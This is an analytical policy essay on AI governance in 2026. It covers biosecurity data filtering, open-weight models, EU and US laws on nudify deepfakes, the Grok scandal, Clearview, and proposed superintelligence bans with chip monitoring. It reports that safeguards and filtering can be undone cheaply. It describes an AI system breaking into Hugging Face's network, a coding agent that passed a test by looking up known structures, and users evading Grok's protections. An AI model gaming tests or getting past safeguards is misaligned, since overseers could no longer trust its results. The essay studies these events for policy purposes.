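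In October 2026, UK AISI published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which tests how long the protection from filtering training data lasts. The researchers trained models that learn from protein sequences by filling in missing parts, much as a chatbot learns by predicting words. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers built models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

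The filtering mainly weakened the models' predictions for viral proteins. Without filtering, the largest models were much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations. With filtering, the same increase in size produced 99% of that improvement on ordinary proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. The loss was greater in larger models, which is encouraging because developers keep building larger ones.

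However, when the researchers retrained the filtered models on the withheld proteins, performance on viruses returned almost completely. Retraining the largest model took at most 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost less than $80. These figures exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, but most protein data is already public.

Filtering looks only a little stronger in chatbots. Maiwald and colleagues report that undoing it takes far more computing than undoing refusal training, but they estimate that someone with the right data and skills could still do it for less than $100 in a model of about 7 billion parameters. The cost rises with model size, and they think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The need for skill may be less of a barrier than it was, since GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can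 help people remove these safeguards. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

The test measured how well the models predict features of viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to make a dangerous virus. Most of the effect came from a single family of viruses, and the researchers trained each model only once. The $80 covers restoring a test score, but not the laboratory work needed to make a weapon, which no model can do for its user.

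### Rebuilding a tool that its makers withheld

A developer who doesn't trust filtering can keep a biological tool private and let only approved scientists use it. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested whether AI could get around this by building a copy. They gave four coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) a scientific paper about a tool, or just its abstract. The agents also got training data and 12 hours on one modest chip, but no internet access. The researchers then compared each copy with the original on one main measure.

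The agents did well on two of the three tools.

- All four matched a private tool for designing molecules, with average scores between 99% and 102% of the original's.
- On ProteinMPNN, a public tool that designs a protein to fit a given shape, the best agent averaged 110% when it had the full paper and the weakest 77%.
- None clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool, which generates new protein structures. One agent appeared to match it, but had built a program that looked up known structures instead of designing new ones.

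An average attempt cost between $13 and $31. Two of the four agents, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, ran on open-weight models, so a closed provider could not have stopped them. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused the task, but Opus 5, also from Anthropic, performed best on ProteinMPNN.

These results are less alarming than they look. A score above 100% means an agent concentrated on the one measure being tested, and the copy may be worse in other ways. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and 17 of the 24 attempts to copy it showed signs that the agent remembered details from its training. The private tool is the fairest test of restricted access, and the researchers found little sign of this there. But it was the simplest of the three tools, and they scored the copies on an easy measure, the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid. The failures on RFdiffusion3 don't prove much either, since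 its own published training program also failed in 12 hours on the same chip.

Keeping details out of the paper would not have helped much. The agents averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN with the abstract alone and 92.2% with the full paper. But they depended on the training data, which the researchers supplied. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models likewise stayed poor at virus families missing from their training data, and recovered only with that data. Both teams therefore suggest controlling access to dangerous data. This could work for data that laboratories have not yet published, but it comes late for data that is already public. Epoch AI found that developers of 46% of biological AI models already share their training data.

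### Defenders who need open models

Security staff often have to show an AI model material that a classifier blocks. The best-known case comes from Hugging Face, which hosts most of the popular open models. In July 2026 an AI system broke into its internal network, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an intrusion. It wanted AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had touched, which required sending real attack commands to a model. The hosted models it tried first blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model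 locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records on the company's own systems.

Fortune (2026), citing a later Hugging Face account, reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work. The attacker turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, so the break-in itself did not involve anyone misusing an open model.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, soon used the story to argue against safeguards. He said that the guardrails had impaired defensive security and that limiting American models on tasks Chinese ones perform only made the country less competitive, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face instead advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and said the case was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. According to its account,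 GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the break-in, but a different AI system, which Hugging Face already used to sort security alerts, had detected it.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its complaint is credible because Anthropic admits that its classifiers block harmless work. Anthropic's verification programmes would solve part of the problem, but they wouldn't help a company that applies in the middle of an attack or one that can't send its passwords to an outside provider. Open models also allow safety research that requires access to a model's parameters and, their supporters argue, limit the power of a few large companies.

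### What governments can still control

A government can prevent all public access to a model only before its first release. China, where the strongest open models come from, appears to be moving towards such control. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. If Beijing adopts it, criminals elsewhere might have to wait longer for strong open models, but other governments would have no say in which models passed the review.

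After a model is released, a government could still order hosting sites such as Hugging Face to delete it. That would stop casual users, but not anyone who already had a copy or knew of a foreign site. Companies that run open models for paying customers are probably a better target. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from these companies, which can check requests and close accounts as Anthropic does.

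Business use is easier to see. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor guide to how widely American businesses use the models, and a tariff would have no payments to tax.

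The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because companies can rename it and build it into other products. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years and cost billions. DoorDash estimates that it would take only six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. The chairmen may still be right about the country as a whole, since someone would first have to find all the copies.

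The report's most relevant evidence on misuse comes from South Korea, where attackers broke into several of the largest banks within days in September and October 2026. According to press reports cited by the chairmen, the attackers used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It is unclear how much the model contributed, or whether a less capable one would have been enough.

Governments have the most direct control over what they buy. Smalley reports that the chairmen want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes American policy in October 2026 as a mixture of purchasing bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors, with no general ban. According to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*, Treasury Secretary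 Scott Bessent raised the possibility in July of going further, with sanctions on foreign models that copy American technology and pressure on the companies that use them.

Such rules could protect Airbnb's customers or a power station from a model with hidden flaws, but they would hardly affect fraudsters, because fraudsters don't bid for federal contracts. The chairmen's main remedy, an American open model good enough to replace the Chinese ones, would also hardly affect criminals, because they could download it too. A bill that was moving through Congress in September would promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It might make American companies less dependent on China.

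## Laws that forbid particular uses of AI

A use ban applies directly to criminals, unlike a rule about government purchases. Many harmful uses are already illegal. For example, sending the false message from a grandson is fraud with or without AI. Legislators have written new bans mainly where older laws left a gap. The clearest example is sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of a real person naked or in a sexual situation.

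For a ban on a particular use of AI to work, legislators must define the forbidden act, someone must detect it, the authorities must attribute it to a person or company within their reach, and the penalty must change what people do. Suppose a boy uploads a classmate's photo to an app that removes clothes, then posts the result in a group chat. The law has to cover the picture even though nobody photographed her naked. She or her school has to find out that it exists. The police have to work out who made it, and the app's owner may be an unknown company abroad. Punishing the boy may not stop his friends from using the app.

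### The practices that the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, originally prohibited eight practices:

- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques in a way that causes significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in a way that causes significant harm
- social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly because of the score
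- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race, religion, sexual orientation or similar traits
- real-time face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with some exceptions

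Several of these definitions contain conditions that a company can dispute. A talking toy that persuades children to do something dangerous would probably break the law, but an advertisement that persuades an adult to buy a sofa would not, because it does no significant harm. The European Commission issued draft guidelines in February 2025 to explain such boundaries, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarised the guidelines' examples for businesses.

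The eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but authorities could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever amount is lower, so an app maker with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

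Enforcement has started slowly. Several member states were late to name the authorities responsible, and no fine under Article 5 seems to have become public in the 16 months since August 2025. This may be because companies have dropped the forbidden products, or because regulators have not looked hard for them.

In 2026 the EU added sexual deepfakes to the AI Act's list of prohibited uses through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that also delayed other parts of the Act. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, but the new prohibitions applied only from 2 December. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both carry the same maximum fine, according to Jarovsky's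 *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The EU already had rules against spreading such images. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, but it covers only online services such as social networks and search engines. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the act could therefore apply to an AI tool built into a social network but not to a separate "nudify" app, which turns ordinary photos into fake nudes. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the amendments, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law on deepfakes and that the package was a chance to fill it.

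### Defining a nudify tool

Legislators can easily define an app advertised as able to undress people. General tools are harder to regulate, because the same image editor can show a customer in a new coat or a classmate without a shirt. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that people make sexual deepfakes with ordinary face-swapping software as well as with purpose-built apps.

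According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the EU ban forbids companies from selling a system intended to make such images, or a general system without reasonable measures to prevent them. It also forbids people from using a system to make them. Adequate safeguards could include ways of detecting abuse, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

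This leaves honest developers a way to comply, but authorities will have to decide which safeguards are adequate. Testers can break most safeguards with enough time, so one successful jailbreak should not be enough to make a product illegal, but a product that generates fake nude images of anyone on request clearly should be illegal. For cases between these extremes, regulators will probably have to compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors. They will also have to decide how to treat a developer that releases an image model with safeguards that users can remove themselves.

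Minnesota's definition is broader. Its law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. A company faces a penalty of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. As written, the law applies even if the person in the photo agreed, and a company that took good precautions could still break the law if one user got past them.

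Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts free speech. Masnick, a critic of both Musk and nudify apps, agreed on the technology blog Techdirt that the law was much too broad and probably unconstitutional.

A district judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue after the law was signed, and also found that the company had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. But on 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order leaves open whether the law is constitutional, but it shows how a large company can delay a rule in court, and how a broad definition can make that easier.

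### Finding the images and removing them

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act targets the publication of intimate images rather than the tools used to make them. President Trump signed it in May 2025, immediately making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people, including deepfakes, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

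Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request the removal of images. They must take down an image and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request. If a platform misses the deadline, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to an agency notice published as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, but these are only a first step and do not show how many images the sites removed.

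The duty helps a victim who knows where an image is, because she can have it removed without identifying the person who made it. But the duty starts only when she finds and reports the image, and thousands of people can see it in 48 hours. The short deadline may also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures, because checking a complaint takes longer than deleting the image.

Victims may miss much of the deepfake pornography that depicts them. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity photos or similar material. The results linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the parliament.

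These cases differ in seriousness. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The researchers found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudify app next to a politician's biography or portrait. In other cases, only a search result remained, and sometimes there may never have been an image. The audit could therefore overstate the problem, but it could also understate it, because a search by name would miss unlabelled pictures.

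Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for relying on victims to find and report images, and for placing its strictest duties on the largest platforms when most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. They add that it sets no fixed removal deadline, unlike the new American and British rules. The December ban may mean fewer new images, but it sets no deadline for removing existing ones.

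### Grok in January 2026

The most serious test of these rules so far involved a large company. In late 2025, users of Musk's social network X found they could post a photo of a real person and ask the chatbot Grok to undress that person. Grok replied in public, so other users saw both the method and the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

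X and xAI could have expected some of this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. None of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA assessed Grok, and one described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system.

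Governments responded quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the DSA later that month. In February French police searched X's offices in Paris as part of a criminal investigation that had grown to include the deepfakes. Britain's data protection authority also opened an inquiry.

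X changed Grok before any regulator had reached a decision, so the changes were not the result of a fine. On 9 January it allowed only paying subscribers to make image requests to Grok on X. Less than a week later, it announced that it had stopped all users from using Grok on X to edit photos of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing. Publicity, the threat of fines and the two national blocks all came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

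The changes also left gaps. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) relayed a Politico report that they did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant. Reuters found in tests that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the Grok platform. That report is weaker evidence about Grok's current safeguards, since a service can still host images that it would no longer make.

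By October xAI was calling its protections against such images "rigorous" and had started suing users who, it alleged, had evaded them. These lawsuits could deter some people, but they also support xAI's claim that users are responsible. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn report on Techdirt that people whose images Grok altered are suing xAI itself, and that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. In some cases, the police acted on reports X had sent to the American clearing house for such material.

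The official investigations have moved much more slowly. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had not yet issued even a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission's case was also still pending in early December.

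It can be hard to work out which services a law covers. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British online safety law applies to services where users interact, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom could therefore investigate Grok's activity on X, but not illegal images that someone made in a private conversation on the separate Grok service, even if the same model could make the same images on X.

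Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban or only better enforcement of the DSA. Better enforcement might have been enough for X, because the company already had duties under the DSA when the scandal began. The new ban fills a gap by covering small nudify apps outside the DSA, but it gives regulators no new way to reach an anonymous owner abroad.

### Clearview AI and the limits of jurisdiction

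European regulators know who runs Clearview AI but have failed to stop it. The New York company collected billions of photos of faces from the internet without asking the people in them. Police can upload a picture of an unknown person to its service and look for matches. Several regulators found that Clearview's practices broke data protection law, long before the AI Act prohibited the indiscriminate collection of photos of faces.

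| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines in euros total almost €96 million. The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting or using the data of people in their countries. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said that Clearview was ignoring the EU decisions and that authorities had found no way to enforce them. Noyb campaigns against Clearview, but Clearview itself had called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

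Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. EU data protection law also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe, and regulators say that Clearview's service does this. Britain has a similar rule. In 2023 a tribunal cancelled the British fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and government agencies, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back.

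A regulator that won that argument would still have to collect its fine. It can usually seize property only in its own country, and an American court might refuse to collect a European fine. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Later in October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. If prosecutors bring charges, executives could be arrested when they travel to Europe, even if Clearview never opens an office there.

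Clearview has accepted limits that an American court could enforce. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. Its disregard for fines that foreign regulators could not enforce is therefore good evidence that a company can ignore a foreign regulator, but much weaker evidence that a large AI company would. Companies such as Google and OpenAI have offices, staff and paying customers in Europe, which they would have to give up to follow Clearview's example.

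### Exemptions for armies and police

Governments often exempt themselves from use bans. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and DLA Piper confirms that these exceptions extend to the prohibited practices. An intelligence agency could therefore use a system that an employer or a city council could not. Police have narrower exceptions, which let them use real-time face recognition in public to look for a kidnapped child, prevent an imminent attack or find a suspect in certain serious crimes, normally with approval from a court or an independent authority. Because of these exceptions, a use ban gives little protection against harm by the state that wrote it. Companies can also continue to develop the forbidden technology for government customers.

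### Users, toolmakers and intermediaries

To reduce the number of fake nudes, legislators can target the people who make them, the companies that supply the tools, or the intermediaries that both depend on, such as social networks, app stores, search engines, payment firms and web hosts.

| Target | Number of actors | Ease of detection | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Potentially millions | Hard, unless someone reports an image or the provider sees the request | Some arrests, but no good measure of deterrence |
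| Toolmakers | A few large companies and many small apps | The tools are easy to find, but the owners of small ones can be hard to identify | xAI restricted Grok, though later tests found failures. The EU ban is only days old |
| Intermediaries | Few large ones, though many small hosts | Easy for large companies with known addresses | Some quick changes and site closures, but little data on the total harm |

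Prosecuting users puts the blame on the people who chose to cause harm, and it is the only approach that works no matter which tool they used. But the police can investigate only a small share of cases, and many offenders are children. A toolmaker's decision affects every user of its product at once, so X could restrict Grok without finding the people who were misusing it. But some of them could switch to a small app or an open-weight model.

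The most practical way to act against a small offshore site is often through the companies it relies on. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 without any authority having to find its owner, and blamed a service provider that had cut it off. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it in Britain. X corrected a fault in its age checks for pornography soon after Ofcom raised it, without being fined.

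These examples don't show that the total number of deepfakes fell, since a closed site's users may move elsewhere. Shultz and colleagues found that search engines still listed pages about 26 members of the European Parliament from sites that were no longer online. They want search engines to remove every result for a website that the authorities have seized. They also want the law to impose duties on app stores, payment firms, web hosts and the companies that register web addresses.

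Regulators are considering the same approach to fraud. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to act against advertising systems that help impersonation scams reach victims. A social network can detect thousands of fake banks buying advertisements, even if it can't tell which AI model wrote the ads.

Intermediaries such as payment firms can also go too far and may drop a lawful adult business along with the nudify apps to avoid trouble. Intermediaries can do very little about someone who makes an image with a downloaded model and sends it to friends in an encrypted chat. The authorities then usually depend on a recipient to report it.

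## What a ban on development would forbid, and how violations would be detected

Officials enforcing a development ban would look for training runs that occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. These are much larger targets than the single picture on one phone that police may have to find to enforce a use ban. The largest developers would therefore be fairly easy to watch at first. But the amount of hardware needed for a given ability keeps falling, and governments can hide a data centre more easily than companies can.

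### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. The bill's permanent ban and temporary pause cover different systems.

The permanent ban forbids anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system would qualify if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold, under which a system would qualify if it matched human performance across a broad range of tasks or if somebody could easily modify it to do so.

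All these definitions are hard to apply in advance. A company learns what a model can do mainly by training and then testing it, so the model would already exist by the time anyone could show it was illegal. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try, so officials would have to infer that from narrower tests, such as whether it can break into a power company's network.

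The pause relies instead on training compute, which a company can estimate before it starts training. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary puts the threshold at 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years, because Congress would delay full staffing if it cut the department's budget.

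After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. This form of licensing could favour companies that already have a charter. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these abilities as a warning sign to watch for, which is a much weaker rule than a ban. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their models could help design biological or chemical weapons, so a ban on precursors might cover models already on sale.

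A company that broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The bill still had no number on 23 September, and it seems to have gone no further since. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. Unfinished bills lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one.

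### The British bill and the MIRI treaty

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced a similar bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition would allow a system that outperformed every doctor and lawyer but could not do this, and it might ban a specialised hacking system that could shut down police communications, even if that system could do nothing else.

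The draft makes the offence easier to prove by punishing recklessness. Prosecutors would not have to show that a company had built a superintelligence, only that it had taken a substantial risk of building one, or of helping someone else to, when a reasonable developer would have held back. The court would presume such a risk if the company's work had materially improved one of four abilities in an AI system acting without meaningful human direction:

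- attacking computer systems
- manipulating people into causing serious harm
- obtaining money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technologies, such as weapons

The draft also bans AI research that AI systems largely direct, with the same penalties as for building superintelligence. Leading developers are trying to automate their research, so this clause could affect them long before anyone came close to superintelligence.

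Individuals could get life in prison. A court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion, the maximum would be £10 billion plus about £14 million a day. The court would also confiscate the model, the code and the hardware, and normally have them destroyed. The prohibition would bind the British government too, unlike the European Union's bans on certain uses of AI, which exempt military systems.

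Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member outside the government argue briefly for a new law. Such bills very rarely pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day of Sobel's speech that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower national security measures. Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (The Next Web, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The bill does not seem to have advanced since.

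The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted an international agreement, which no state has signed. According to Barnett's summary in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would prohibit training above a compute limit and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track chip production and restrict research that could make the limit useless. Each state would check that the others complied. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still train small models or models for narrow, safe purposes.

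| | Sanders–Casar bill | Sobel bill (ControlAI draft) | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Ability, plus compute during the pause | Ability to defeat the state | Training compute |
| Compute limit | 10²⁵ operations | None | Yes, with monitoring of chips |
| Duration | Permanent ban, temporary pause | Permanent | Until development is safe |
| Maximum penalty | Dissolution, 20 years in prison | 10% of turnover plus daily fines, life in prison | Left to each state |
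| Reach | United States | United Kingdom | All states that sign |

### Villasenor's objections

In his 2023 Brookings commentary against a training moratorium, John Villasenor argued that no American authority had clear legal power to order one. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, exists partly to protect competition, and a moratorium would make companies stop competing. The Sanders–Casar bill answers most of this objection, because Congress itself would impose the ban and create the agency. Villasenor accepted that Congress has broad but not unlimited power over commerce. The courts would still have to decide whether the First Amendment protects training a model.

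Villasenor also doubted that anyone could define the forbidden work, asking what size of system the moratorium would cover, who would measure it, and whether it would extend to research that makes smaller systems more powerful. The bill defines the size with a number. Later writers largely agree with Villasenor about research. Barnett and Aaron Scher, another MIRI researcher, think that a limit on training would not last long without restrictions on research.

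Another objection was that an American moratorium would not bind companies and governments abroad, which would continue development. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but neither would bind a country that refused to cooperate. The British draft covers only activities in the United Kingdom, including projects partly abroad if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in Britain. It might therefore cover Google DeepMind if staff in London designed and ran a model trained in an American data centre, but it would not if those staff also moved to America.

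Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A treaty could properly address that objection, but getting one would be politically difficult. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Villasenor thought secret training would be hard to spot. He also thought the government had too few people and too little technology to check compliance, and that it would not raid companies as the police had raided bars during Prohibition. In his view, it would also have no easy way to list the companies and universities that ought to certify their compliance. Later proposals try to solve these problems by monitoring hardware.

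### The hardware behind 10²⁵ operations

A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and the speed of each one. For 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, this gives

*10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds*

or about 29 days. The table shows the time and electricity that other numbers of chips would need, assuming that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

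| Chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 100 | 7.9 years | 140 kilowatts |
| 8 | 99 years | 11 kilowatts |

A small group could not reach the threshold just by taking longer. A company that wanted to finish within a month would need about as much electricity as 12,000 American homes. The local power company would notice that much use, but it could not tell whether the chips were training a model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Inspectors could therefore use electricity records to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation.

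### Tracking the chips

A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. They depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. With these companies' cooperation, a government could require them to record every buyer and deliver new chips only to monitored data centres. Barnett thinks this would be much easier than finding chips that have already been sold.

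Most existing AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes violations easier to detect. The British draft would have the government designate the main suppliers of computing power, such as cloud companies, which would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report suspected violations. The records would give officials much of the list that Villasenor said they lacked. A dishonest customer could lie about its purpose or split an order among several suppliers, so officials would have to compare the suppliers' records.

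In March 2026, Sanders proposed another, similar bill that would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed safety and other laws. The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each data centre and could inspect sites and demand records, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Tracking most of the chips may not be enough, because a small percentage of a large stock can still be a dangerous number. Suppose a country has 5 million AI chips and its government finds 99% of them. Someone who gathered the missing 50,000 in one place could perform 10²⁵ operations in about six days.

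Investigators who follow supply chains and payments can miss smuggled chips, which may have no formal sales records. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips, or refuse to let anyone count the chips at their military sites.

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what its chips are used for, because the same chips can do both lawful and forbidden work. Barnett wants monitoring that can distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) without revealing too much about the work. But the operator might learn to defeat the monitoring, and other states might suspect this even if it were not true. A government could then let inspectors see everything that runs on the chips. As a last resort, it could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would be convincing but expensive, because nobody could use those chips for existing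 models either.

### How the threshold loses its force

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, and shows the training times on 10,000 chips.

| | Reduction of 3 times a year | Reduction of 60 times a year |
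|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁵ operations (29 days) | 10²⁵ operations (29 days) |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (10 days) | 1.7 × 10²³ (12 hours) |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ (3 days) | 2.8 × 10²¹ (12 minutes) |

At either rate, a company could build the same model after one year without reaching the legal threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would extend the law to more harmless work and require inspectors to watch smaller clusters.

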